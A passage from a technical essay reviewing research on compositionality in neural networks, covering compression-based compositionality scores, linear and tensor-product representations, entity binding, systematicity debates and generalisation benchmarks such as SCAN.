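Elmoznino and colleagues first tested C(Z) on artificial vectors that they had generated from known tables. They varied one property at a time and repeated each setting with ten random seeds:

- The score rose with the length of the sentences.
- It fell when words had meanings only in larger groups.
- It fell when each word contributed more numbers.
- It was highest for a medium-sized vocabulary.

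In a second set of experiments, a grammar combined the word vectors, using a separate matrix for each rule. The score fell as the number of rules increased. Topological similarity, an older measure of whether similar sentences have similar vectors, moved in the opposite direction from the score when sentence length or word vector size changed.

These results show that the formula behaves as intended, but they don't test whether anyone can find the right sentences for a given set of vectors. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated the scores from the programs that had generated the data, which are not always the shortest ones. For example, the experiment that varied the size of the word groups had 1,000 vectors of 64 numbers each, or 64,000 numbers in total, but the table for groups of four words had 160,000.

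When the sentences were given, they estimated K(Z|W^L) by prequential coding. They wrote out the first vectors in full, trained a network to predict vectors from sentences, used its predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits, then retrained it and repeated the process. The total code is short if the network learns the mapping from few examples. They applied this method to artificial languages from a game with 64 objects, like those counted above. When the players trained normally, C^L was 1. It was higher with iterated learning, in which the experimenters periodically reset the players and train them on the previous generation's language.

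For their natural-language experiment, Elmoznino and colleagues machine-translated about 414,000 English image captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. They used each sentence's vector from a multilingual embedding model as a proxy for its meaning. The four languages other than English had similar compositionality scores, with Japanese scoring slightly higher. Elmoznino and colleagues take this as support for the view that all natural languages are about equally compositional.

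The experiment cannot show that much. Elmoznino and colleagues assumed that K(Z) was the same for all four languages instead of measuring it, so only relative scores are available. The network that did the compressing also had the same architecture and word vectors as the one that produced the "meanings", so the result measures how quickly that kind of network relearns its own treatment of each language. They also warn that the translations and vectors may be better for some languages than for others, and that the vectors probably miss much of what sentences mean to people.

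### How stable the scores are

No algorithm can find the shortest description in general, so estimates of K are only upper bounds, and dividing one upper bound by another does not bound the true ratio in either direction. Prequential coding also depends on the learner. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) lists the architecture, training method and initial parameters among its assumptions. Changing any of them can change the score of the same vectors.

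The score also depends on the choice of programming language. This choice changes K by at most a constant, though *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that versions of K with limits on time and memory lose such universal properties. Even a constant can change the ratio. If K(Z) is 100,000 bits and K(Z|W) is 1,000, the score is 100. If another programming language adds 1,000 bits to both, the score is about 50. The most compositional representations are the most sensitive to this because their denominators are the smallest.

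C(Z) has another problem when the sentences are not given. In the artificial example with 40 numbers in the table, the formulas of Elmoznino and colleagues imply about 53,000 bits for the sentences, 350 for the table and 129,000 for random noise in the vectors, which gives a score of about 1.4. But we could lengthen each sentence with symbols that encode the noise, and let f add it back. The noise would take as many bits as before, but they would be counted as part of W instead of the corrections. The program would be only a few instructions longer, yet the score would exceed 100.

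*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) describes the general difficulty that a coding scheme can move information from one part of a description to another while the total stays about the same. Limiting vocabulary and sentence length would prevent this, but someone would have to choose and justify the limits, as with the composition function in TRE. C^L avoids this problem because its sentences are given.

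### Whether a model uses the structure

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, adapt the compression ratio to programs that language models write. In their task, each letter of a four-letter string determines four cells of a 4 × 4 grid. The model sees all 16 strings with their grids and must write a program that reproduces them. Xu and colleagues convert the program into a table of rules and add a penalty for each wrong grid. The best possible table has size 40 and scores 100, while a list of all the examples has size 320 and scores 0.

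OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 96 for its programs when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57 when it controlled a square block, 27 for a column and 1 for four random cells. The task is equally compositional in all four cases, so the differences come from how easily the model noticed the pattern. The scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy on new strings. With square blocks, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 2 for its programs but predicted 87% of the unseen grids correctly. A model's written rules are therefore poor evidence of how it produces its answers.

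Scores for internal vectors have a similar limitation. Suppose we append a perfectly additive code for the words to each of a network's vectors, and the next layer multiplies the appended numbers by zero. The network behaves exactly as before, but its vectors now look more compositional. A score calculated from the vectors alone cannot distinguish this network from one that relies on the code.

*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) tests separately whether a model's vectors for composite concepts are roughly sums of the vectors for their parts, and whether such sums can explain the model's predictions. It tests the second by training new classifiers on the vectors instead of using the model's own output, but these classifiers may pick up information that the model ignores.

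Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, found that models' vectors can contain information about how adjectives and nouns combine that the models' answers don't reliably reflect. One of their tests was whether a sentence still holds without its adjective. If a runner set a new record, the runner set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. Linear classifiers trained on the models' vectors did better than chance across models and layers. The models' own answers were far less consistent. Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers show only that the information is present. To find out whether a model uses it, they suggest changing the activations and checking how this affects the answers.

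## Sums of features and bindings of words to roles

The linear representation hypothesis is more specific than compositionality, because it says what the composition function is. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state it in two steps. A network's vector h encodes a set of concepts, and each concept has a fixed vector. The vector h is then their sum:

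h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Sparse autoencoders use a weighted version, in which a concept can be present to a greater or lesser degree.

The formula forbids interaction between concepts. If "black" and "white" contribute the same vectors whatever noun follows, then

h(black cat) − h(white cat) = h(black dog) − h(white dog).

A network that violates this equation doesn't add vectors for these four concepts.

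### The order problem

"The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words. If each word is a concept, both sentences get the same sum, as they did under Buridan's proposal.

Adding a vector for each role doesn't distinguish the two sentences, because actor + subject + chef + object is the same sum for both. Role vectors would be enough if every vector described only one word, since the vector at "actor" could be actor + subject and the vector at "chef" could be chef + object. But the sum is still ambiguous when one vector has to describe the whole sentence. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found such vectors at the full stop. They trained decoders to reconstruct simple sentences from that vector alone, and the decoders made no errors for any of seven language models.

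One fix is to treat each pairing of a word with a role as a separate concept. "The actor will see the chef" is then represented as the sum actor-as-subject + see-as-verb + chef-as-object, which differs from the sum for the reversed sentence. But 50,000 words and 50 roles make 2.5 million such concepts, whereas separate lists of words and roles have only 50,050 entries in total.

McCoy and colleagues consider it unlikely that language models learn so many separate concepts. Storage is probably not the obstacle, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if few features are active at once, a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, and later layers can still read them easily. The loss of shared structure is more serious, because the repaired hypothesis does not relate actor-as-subject to actor-as-object, so what a network learns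 about one does not necessarily carry over to the other.

The repair resembles type raising. Here the richer objects are words in roles, which let us keep addition. However, LIFT computes every name's raised meaning from its old meaning by a single rule, whereas the repair has no rule for computing the vector for actor-as-object. Each combination has its own entry, as in Zadrozny's tables.

### Tensor product representations

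The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a rule for such combinations in 1990. In a tensor product representation, each word, or filler, has a vector f, and each role has a vector r. To bind a word to its role, we multiply every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table of numbers called the outer product, f ⊗ r. We then add the tables for all the words in the sentence.

Suppose "actor" is (1, 2), "chef" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, the calculation for our two sentences is as follows:

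| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| actor ⊗ subject | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| chef ⊗ object | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Sum for "the actor will see the chef" | (4, 3) | (3, 1) |
| chef ⊗ subject | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| actor ⊗ object | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Sum for "the chef will see the actor" | (4, 1) | (3, 2) |

The sums differ, and we can recover the words from them by unbinding. To find the subject, we use (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Its dot products with the two rows of the first sum are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (1, 2), the vector for "actor". The second sum gives (3, 1), the vector for "chef". To find the object, we use (0, 1).

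Exact unbinding requires that no role vector be a linear combination of the others. At most two role vectors can meet this condition if each has two numbers, so adding a role for the verb would require a third number in each vector. If both roles had the same vector, the two sentences would again have the same sum.

We can't expect a trained network to lay out its numbers so neatly. Researchers therefore allow a linear transformation of the table:

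h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. This is still a sum with one vector for each word in a role, but each of these vectors now depends on a word vector and a role vector that also occur in other combinations. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major alternative schemes for binding words to roles in vectors are special cases of this formula, so a good fit does not show which scheme a network uses.

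### How well the formula fits

Zhang and McCoy first tested the formula on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector. The networks had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. Zhang and McCoy fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to each network's final vector, then replaced it with the vector the formula produced. From this replacement, the network's decoder still produced the whole sequence correctly 99.97% of the time.

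The language tests used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula accounted for 90% to 94% of the variation (R²) in the vectors of three sentence-embedding models, and 64% to 74% in the full-stop vectors of three language models. The unexplained variation may or may not affect the models' behaviour. In the network that reversed sequences most simply, R² was only 0.83, yet the decoder made no errors.

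Zhang and McCoy also derive four common research methods from the formula:

- In an additive analogy, one subtracts the vector for one sentence from another and adds the difference to a third. If two sentences differ only in their subjects, everything else cancels, which leaves W((f − f′) ⊗ r). This difference is the same whatever the verb and object are.
- A linear probe is a classifier that reads, say, the subject from a vector. One can build it without training by approximately reversing W, unbinding the subject role and comparing the result with each word's vector.
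- A sparse autoencoder can have one feature for each word in a role, which measures how strongly the unbound vector matches that word.
- Activation patching replaces a vector from one input with the corresponding vector from another. If only the subject differs, one can calculate the replacement by adding the difference between the two bindings.

The constructed versions performed about as well as the usual ones in most cases. The patching effects across layers and tokens were almost identical (correlations above 0.999).

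The fits show that the vectors for pairs of a word and a role approximately add up, but not that the vectors for different pairs are related. The fits and all four derivations would work equally well if every word in a role had an unrelated vector. For the sentences, Zhang and McCoy gave each filler at least 128 numbers, although there were only 82 words, and each role four numbers, although there were only three roles. No filler therefore has to be a combination of the others, and W can map each pair to any vector, so the formula can contain a lookup table of pairs.

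McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and test for it by withholding pairs from the fit. In an experiment with sequences of letters, they fitted the formula without any sequence that had C in third place, although the network had been trained on such sequences. A lookup table has no entry for a missing pair. Someone who knew which letters were missing could still only guess their places, and with n missing letters would be right once in n! attempts. With several pairs missing, the formula did clearly better than such guessing in almost all the letter networks, in all seven language models, and in five of six tasks that OpenAI's GPT-OSS performed.

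Zhang and McCoy ran a smaller version of this test. They withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, and R² for the embedding models fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. This result is much better evidence of shared word and role vectors than the original fits, but they did not repeat the test for the language models.

Zhang and McCoy specified the roles by hand. All their sentences had the same form, with the subject always the second word, so their results can't distinguish a grammatical role from a position. McCoy and colleagues used more varied sentences and found that positions counted from both ends of the sentence fit the full-stop vectors better than grammatical roles did.

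Grammar mattered more when GPT-OSS had to transform a sentence. Roles such as "adjective of the object" then gave the best fit, and editing them changed the output. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vectors for "polite" as an object adjective and added those for "polite" as a subject adjective, so that the model would respond as if the economists had been polite. Such edits worked 98% of the time when the task was to put a sentence into the present tense.

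### Circles and onions

The linear representation hypothesis often includes a second claim, that each feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives counterexamples. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the vectors for the days of the week lie in order on a circle, as do those for the months.

Many features that take two numbers to describe are really two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and breeds of dog might be parts that are never active together. A circle also takes two numbers to describe, but it does not split in either way. If we know how far to the right the tip of a clock hand is, only two heights are possible,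 and turning the clock does not change this.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with days and months, as Engels and colleagues confirmed by changing the vectors. A sparse autoencoder is likely to cover such a circle with many similar dictionary vectors, so someone who reads the vectors one at a time can miss the circle. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping similar dictionary vectors.

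Zhang and McCoy's statement of the linear representation hypothesis permits multidimensional features, although they count such features as a difficulty for it. Their statement assigns one vector to Monday and another to Tuesday, without restricting where these vectors lie. Engels and colleagues also treat a representation as a sum of features, but allow each feature to have several dimensions.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) challenges the claim that each feature has its own direction or subspace. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine symbols. The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol in every position and marked the position by magnitude. We can similarly store the digits 3, 1 and 2 as the number 3.12. We get the first digit by rounding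 down, and the second by subtracting 3, multiplying by ten and rounding down again. No linear function of the number gives the second digit. Csordás and colleagues call the networks' representations "onion representations" because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

To test this, they tried to replace single symbols in the stored sequence. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence:

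| Numbers in the network's state | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each pair of neighbours | Symbols scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The evidence for onions comes from the small networks, where scaling works but both linear methods fail. Success with scaling is not enough on its own, because the values in the last column are also high for large networks, which have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and they point out that onions suit only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order.

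An onion is still a sum, in which scale encodes the role. It can be written as a tensor product representation with one number per role, but the role vectors are then all multiples of each other, so linear unbinding is impossible. Zhang and McCoy saw something similar in one of their reversing networks. A linear probe identified the first number only 59% of the time, although the decoder could reproduce almost every sequence from the fitted formula.

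A vector can be a sum of features even when a linear map cannot read each feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calls the first property linear representation and the second, being readable by a linear map, linear accessibility. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes a related distinction for superposition, in which a vector stores more features than it has numbers, based on whether a linear decoder can recover a feature. The difference also matters for alignment maps, which may be linear or non-linear.

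### Binding entities to attributes

Grammatical roles do not solve every binding problem. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", Pete and Ann are both subjects, so something else must connect Ann with pie. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that language models give each pair an abstract label, a binding ID, and encode it in the vectors for both members. To answer a question about what Ann loves, the model retrieves the food with the same ID as Ann.

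If this is correct, swapping the stored vectors for "jam" and "pie" should leave Ann connected with pie, because the IDs move with the words. The experiments confirmed this. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a more direct test, which subtracts one ID's average vector at the name in the question and adds the other's. The model should then give the other pair's attribute, even for names not used to compute the averages.

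Longer lists require a more complicated account. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared three ways in which a model might retrieve an answer. Suppose the text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The experimenters copy the vector at the last token of the second text into the model as it processes the first. The answer depends on what that vector contains:

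- If it contains a position, the answer is "jam", from the second pair.
- If it contains the name Ann, the answer is "ale".
- If it points directly to the word "pie", the answer is "pie".

Models used a mixture of all three mechanisms. With 20 pairs or larger groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. A model combining the three mechanisms predicted next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. A single list of positional roles therefore cannot describe how these language models retrieve entities.

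A token's vector may also describe more than one entity. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds separate slots for the current and previous entities, and the vectors for the same trait in the two slots are largely orthogonal. The model could be using unrelated vectors for each trait in each slot, or a tensor product representation with orthogonal role vectors. One could distinguish these by checking whether the relations between traits are the same in both slots.

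Role information can also be missing from the part of a vector that is easiest to read. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied the small part of each activation vector that researchers can translate into vocabulary words. In three language models, linear probes identified who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full vector, but did worse on the readable part than on a random part of the same size. So a list of active words may omit the roles even when the model encodes them.

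### What would refute each hypothesis

The claim that a vector is a sum of features can be refuted only if the features are specified in advance. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) observes that no counterexample can refute the weak version, on which only some concepts are linear, because one can always say that the concept in question was not one of the linear ones. The survey therefore proposes a definition that specifies both how the representation forms and which interventions should affect the output.

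The strong version, on which all concepts are linear, can similarly avoid refutation if we may add features freely. We can give every whole input its own feature, so that each sum has a single term and the hypothesis is true of any network. Tensor product representations can also fit any network if every context may have its own role. We can test both claims by fixing the features or roles and then predicting vectors that we did not use in the fit. Having more roles does not guarantee success in such a test. For the letter networks, McCoy and colleagues found that a scheme with 729 roles, based on neighbouring letters, always did worse than one with 21 roles based on position.

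Under these conditions, each claim has a possible counterexample:

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| A vector is the sum of vectors for the listed concepts | Changing one concept shifts the vector differently depending on the others |
| Each feature is a single direction | The network uses a feature that needs several dimensions and does not split |
| A linear map can read every feature | A non-linear decoder recovers a feature that the best linear one cannot |
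| Word and role vectors are shared across combinations | The fitted formula fails on withheld combinations |
| Binding IDs connect entities with attributes | Exchanging the IDs does not change which attribute the model retrieves |

A failed test on withheld combinations may only reflect noise. The formula did not clearly beat the baseline for GPT-OSS on arithmetic or for a small transformer that interleaved letters, and McCoy and colleagues do not treat these cases as refutations. A failure would be more convincing if the formula fit the familiar combinations closely and the model handled the withheld ones correctly, but the formula still fit the withheld ones poorly.

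## Whether handling new combinations requires compositional representations

Most arguments for compositionality start from the observation that a person or network can handle new combinations. Composing these from familiar parts would explain this ability, so, the argument goes, the meanings or representations involved must be compositional. This is an inference to the best explanation, and it fails if something weaker than compositionality explains the behaviour equally well.

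### Arguments about speakers

Nobody could learn the meanings of all English sentences one at a time, so speakers must learn a finite stock of words and constructions and derive the meanings of sentences from these. Pagin and Westerståhl call this the argument from learnability. The argument from novelty starts from the fact that people understand sentences they have never heard. Both show at most that speakers can compute the meanings of new sentences, and computable meanings need not be compositional, as the example of "107" showed.

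Pagin and Westerståhl also question whether a sentence no one has used already has a meaning. Perhaps people give each new sentence a meaning when they first encounter it, and agree with one another because their minds work alike. This doubt doesn't arise for a trained network, because its parameters already fix its output probabilities for every possible input.

The argument from productivity, that a language can express endlessly many thoughts, supports even less. Any haphazard pairing of endlessly many strings of words with endlessly many thoughts would make a language productive. Communication provides better evidence, because people who hear the same news report mostly agree on the meanings of sentences they have never heard before, and guesswork would not produce so much agreement. But this too shows only that people can compute the meanings.

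*Compositionality, Computability, and Complexity* (2020) shows that non-compositional meanings can take too long to compute, but only for grammars that put no restrictions on what combines with what. English grammar has many such restrictions, so the result does not establish that handling new combinations in English requires compositional representations.

Werning (2005), in *Right and Wrong Reasons for Compositionality*, gives an example of a productive language that is not compositional. Suppose "Lou and Lee are brothers" and "Lee and Lou are brothers" are synonyms, and a sentence in quotation marks refers to that sentence. The two quotations then refer to different sentences, so swapping synonyms inside quotation marks changes the meaning. Yet quotations can be nested without limit, and anyone can work out what each one refers to. Werning also describes a compositional treatment, in which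 a quotation spells out the expression letter by letter. The example therefore shows that productivity does not imply compositionality, but not that English is non-compositional.

The argument from systematicity is that anyone who understands "Mary loves John" also understands "John loves Mary". Werning points out that "Mary loves ice cream" can't be reversed this way, since "Ice cream loves Mary" makes no sense. In his view, whether such a swap works depends on semantic categories, which are classes of expressions that can replace each other without producing nonsense. Pagin and Westerståhl add that systematicity is hard to refute, because when we can't understand a recombined sentence, we conclude that it has no meaning rather than that we have failed to understand it.

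Werning's categories explain why "John loves Mary" has a meaning, but not how a listener knows which meaning it has. Someone could know that the sentence makes sense and still take it to mean that John owes Mary money. To rule out that reading, "loves" must contribute the same thing to "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The formal definition of compositionality does not require this, as Pelletier's language of houses and turtles showed. Systematicity is therefore better evidence for uniform rules than for compositionality as such.

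### Fodor and Pylyshyn on neural networks

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue that the mind is not, in its basic design, a neural network. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q" can infer it from "P and Q and R".
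2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the related thoughts have the same parts, and that mental processes respond to how these parts are arranged.
4. The representations in neural networks have no such parts.

A network could have one feature for John as the lover and another for John as the beloved. If these features are no more closely related than any other two, the network's ability to represent John loving someone gives no reason to expect that it can represent someone loving John. The same objection applies to the repaired linear representation hypothesis, which has unrelated vectors for actor-as-subject and actor-as-object.

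Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might implement a system of symbols, as a computer's circuits do. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for anyone who models the mind as a network. A network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to a language of thought.

Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, disputes the fourth step. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a complex representation to contain its parts literally, as the formula "P & Q" contains the letter "P". Van Gelder calls this concatenative compositionality. He distinguishes it from functional compositionality, which requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from it.

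His example uses Gödel numbers, which encode formulas as whole numbers. If "not" has the number 3 and P has the number 5, then "not P" has the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Neither a 3 nor a 5 appears in the numeral 1944, but we can recover both by factorising it. Tensor product representations are another example, since we can recover a word from them by unbinding its role.

The distinction shows that a network can represent structure without containing symbols. However, being able to recover the parts is a weak requirement. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered whole prompts from a language model's vectors, so a model could meet van Gelder's condition without using the parts. To explain systematicity, van Gelder adds that similarly built representations should have similar vectors and that the network's processes should be sensitive to this similarity. He admitted in 1989 that researchers had hardly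 begun to build such processes.

### Tests with withheld combinations

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, studied this question by training recurrent networks on some of the commands in an artificial language, SCAN, and testing them on the others. SCAN has 13 words and 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping.

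When the commands were split at random, the best network trained on 80% of the language got 99.8% of the test commands right. Training on only 4% still gave about 93% accuracy. But even when the training set held just 2% of the language, every test command without "and" or "after" also occurred in training, alone or as part of a longer command. A network could therefore memorise the short commands and learn only how to join them.

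Lake and Baroni also trained networks on commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network reached 20.8% accuracy. Giving it the correct output length raised its accuracy to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point caused much of the failure, but not all of it.

In another test, the network learns "jump" only on its own but learns the other verbs in all their combinations, such as "walk twice". Recurrent networks failed when tested on new combinations such as "jump twice". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) links the failure to the network's vector for "jump", which does not become similar to the vectors for other verbs. The network may therefore have failed to learn what kind of word "jump" is, rather than failed to compose. To exclude this explanation, the same paper withheld from training combinations like "jump around right", whose words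 all appeared in other combinations. The networks generalised more often but still did not learn the rule.

*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) concludes that recurrent networks generalise by similarity, which is enough when training and test data are split at random but not when the test requires a rule. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, so a network might pass it without generalising strongly.

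In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues compared three types of network on instructions for editing strings. For example, "repeat reverse A B C" gives C B A C B A. In one test, they removed four pairs of neighbouring functions, such as "swap repeat", from the training data but kept the individual functions in other combinations. In another, they trained the networks on instructions with up to eight functions and tested them on longer ones.

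| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set, correct answers | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Withheld pairs of functions, correct answers | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| More functions than in training, correct answers | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Same answer after swapping common synonyms | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Same answer after swapping synonyms seen only in the simplest instructions | 60% | 58% | 90% |

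The ordinary test set also contained new inputs, so new inputs alone do not explain the drop on withheld pairs. The functions in these pairs were somewhat rarer in the new training data, which may have made them harder to learn. Hupkes and colleagues also suggest that a network may treat a frequent pair, such as "repeat copy", as a single operation. It could then answer many new instructions correctly without representing each function separately.

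The last two rows of the table apply the substitution test to behaviour. Hupkes and colleagues gave each of four functions a second name and checked whether swapping the names changed a network's output. The networks often failed this test. Failure was possible because the experimenters decided which names were synonyms, whereas a language model's vectors pass the test automatically.

### Training networks to generalise

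Each of these networks learned one fixed language. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) instead trained a small transformer on 100,000 tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In every task, the network sees a few examples and has to respond to new instructions. In one task they reserved for testing, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one, and "kiki" swaps the order of what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one.

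Memorising combinations does not help with such tasks, because the words change their meanings from one task to the next. Lake and Baroni also made sure that no training grammar would match the test grammar, even if its words and colours were renamed or its rules reordered.

The best trained network answered every test instruction correctly when it gave its most probable answers. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, it got 82.4% right, compared with 80.7% for 25 people. These figures are similar partly because the training data included human-like errors at about the rate at which people made them.

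The effect of training is clearer in the results on SCAN. A transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" test wrong with ordinary training, but only 0.22% wrong with training that repeatedly exchanged the meanings of words of the same type. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore wrong if they meant that networks cannot be systematic, but the architecture does not guarantee systematicity. Hupkes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that also supports this lack of a guarantee. Among many networks that differed only in their initial parameters, very few learned to compose functions.

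The exchanges also show the network which words are interchangeable, which is roughly what Werning's semantic categories specify. The network did not learn from them to handle longer or more complex structures. Its error rate was 100% on SCAN's length test and on three types of new sentence structure in another benchmark.

Lake and Baroni wrote in 2023 that systematicity was at least an open question for GPT-4, but neither that remark nor the SCAN results are much evidence about current models. It is harder to establish which combinations are new to these models, because their training sets cover much of the web and SCAN itself has been public for years. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a rule for the test, as Xu and colleagues did in 2026 with their letters and grids. In that test, DeepSeek-V3.2 could handle most new combinations without correctly stating how to compose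 them.

### From generalisation to orthogonal sums

Generalisation does imply a particular structure if we add enough assumptions. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, study encoders that turn an image into a vector. Each image has a value for each of several concepts, such as colour and shape, and a linear classifier reads each concept from the vector. The encoder stays fixed while the classifiers learn from a limited set of combinations. Uselis and colleagues make three assumptions:

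- For every combination of values, there is some vector that the classifiers would assign to it.
- Classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all combinations correctly.
- Classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

The theorem covers concepts with two values and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the standard logistic loss. A training set may contain any selection of one more than half of the possible combinations, or one starting combination and, for each concept, the combination that differs from it only in that concept. If the classifiers generalise under these conditions, every vector is a sum with one term per concept, and changes to different concepts move the vector in perpendicular directions. Conversely, vectors of this kind guarantee generalisation in the same setting.

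A small example shows where the right angles come from. Every vector in the two columns below is the sum of a colour and a shape, but the change in colour is at right angles to the change in shape only in the first column.

| Image | Orthogonal vectors | Slanted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| blue square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| red circle | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| red square | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

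Suppose we train the shape classifier on three images, leaving out the blue square. Gradient descent approaches the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest circle and the nearest square. For the orthogonal vectors, this boundary is where the first number is 0.5, so the classifier correctly identifies the blue square. For the slanted vectors, it is where the first number is 1.5, so the classifier misclassifies the blue square as a circle. Another line would separate all the slanted circles from the squares, but training on these three images does not find it. The right angles are therefore necessary for learning a correct classifier from few combinations.

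The assumption about equal probabilities also matters. If we move the red square in the orthogonal column to (1.1, 1), the vectors are no longer exact sums. Colour and shape classifiers trained on any three of them still classify the fourth correctly, but the classifiers' probabilities depend on which three we chose. Classifying every new combination correctly therefore doesn't imply additivity, even with linear classifiers.

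Uselis and colleagues call the equal probabilities an idealisation, and acknowledge that in practice the encoder learns once from a single dataset. They allow only linear classifiers because a sufficiently powerful non-linear one could memorise the answer for every vector, as long as different inputs have different vectors. Language models meet that condition, so without a restriction like this the theorem would not constrain how their vectors are arranged.

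A second result requires only that linear classifiers be correct for all combinations. The vectors must then have at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, however many values each concept has. This is compatible with the result that a layer can store exponentially many features, which holds when few features are active at once, whereas here every concept always has a value.

Uselis and colleagues also examined trained image encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. Sums of one vector per concept accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the encoders' vectors, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Classifiers trained on 10% of all combinations did better on new ones when the encoder's vectors were more additive, though the encoders may already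 have seen those combinations in their own training.

These measurements come from vision, and lists of concept values leave out much of what language expresses. Uselis and colleagues note that such lists do not capture which attribute belongs to which object. The lists also do not capture who did what to whom, so the theorem does not explain how a language model distinguishes "the actor who sees the chef" from "the actor whom the chef sees".

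### Different vectors behind the same behaviour

Suppose the vectors in one layer of a network are exact sums. We can apply an invertible non-linear function to them and have the next layer undo it first. The network still gives the same output for every input, but the vectors in that layer are no longer sums. So no behavioural test can establish that a network's vectors are additive, even if it covers every possible input.

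Behavioural tests examine the function that a network computes, which Duneau separates from the network's internal structure. Duneau defines a model as generalising compositionally, relative to a set of rules, if being right on the training examples ensures that it is right on everything one can build from the same parts by those rules. If the training examples contain all the parts and the model gets them right, a single wrong answer on a new combination shows that it does not generalise in this sense.

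Success can rule out the simplest kind of memorisation. Lake and Baroni's transformer has about 1.4 million parameters, too few to store a separate answer for each of 10^16 sentences. If it answered a large random sample of them correctly, it would have to use some regularity. That regularity might still involve larger units than a linguist would choose, such as the pairs of functions that Hupkes and colleagues suspected. A network that relies on such pairs can get a perfect score unless experimenters withhold one of them, and they can withhold only the pairs they think of.

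## From composing features to explaining behaviour

A network's behaviour does not reveal how its vectors are arranged, but researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, hope to use a network's features to predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. Additive vectors are not enough for these predictions, because the network's later layers do much more than add.

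### The argument for explaining models by their features

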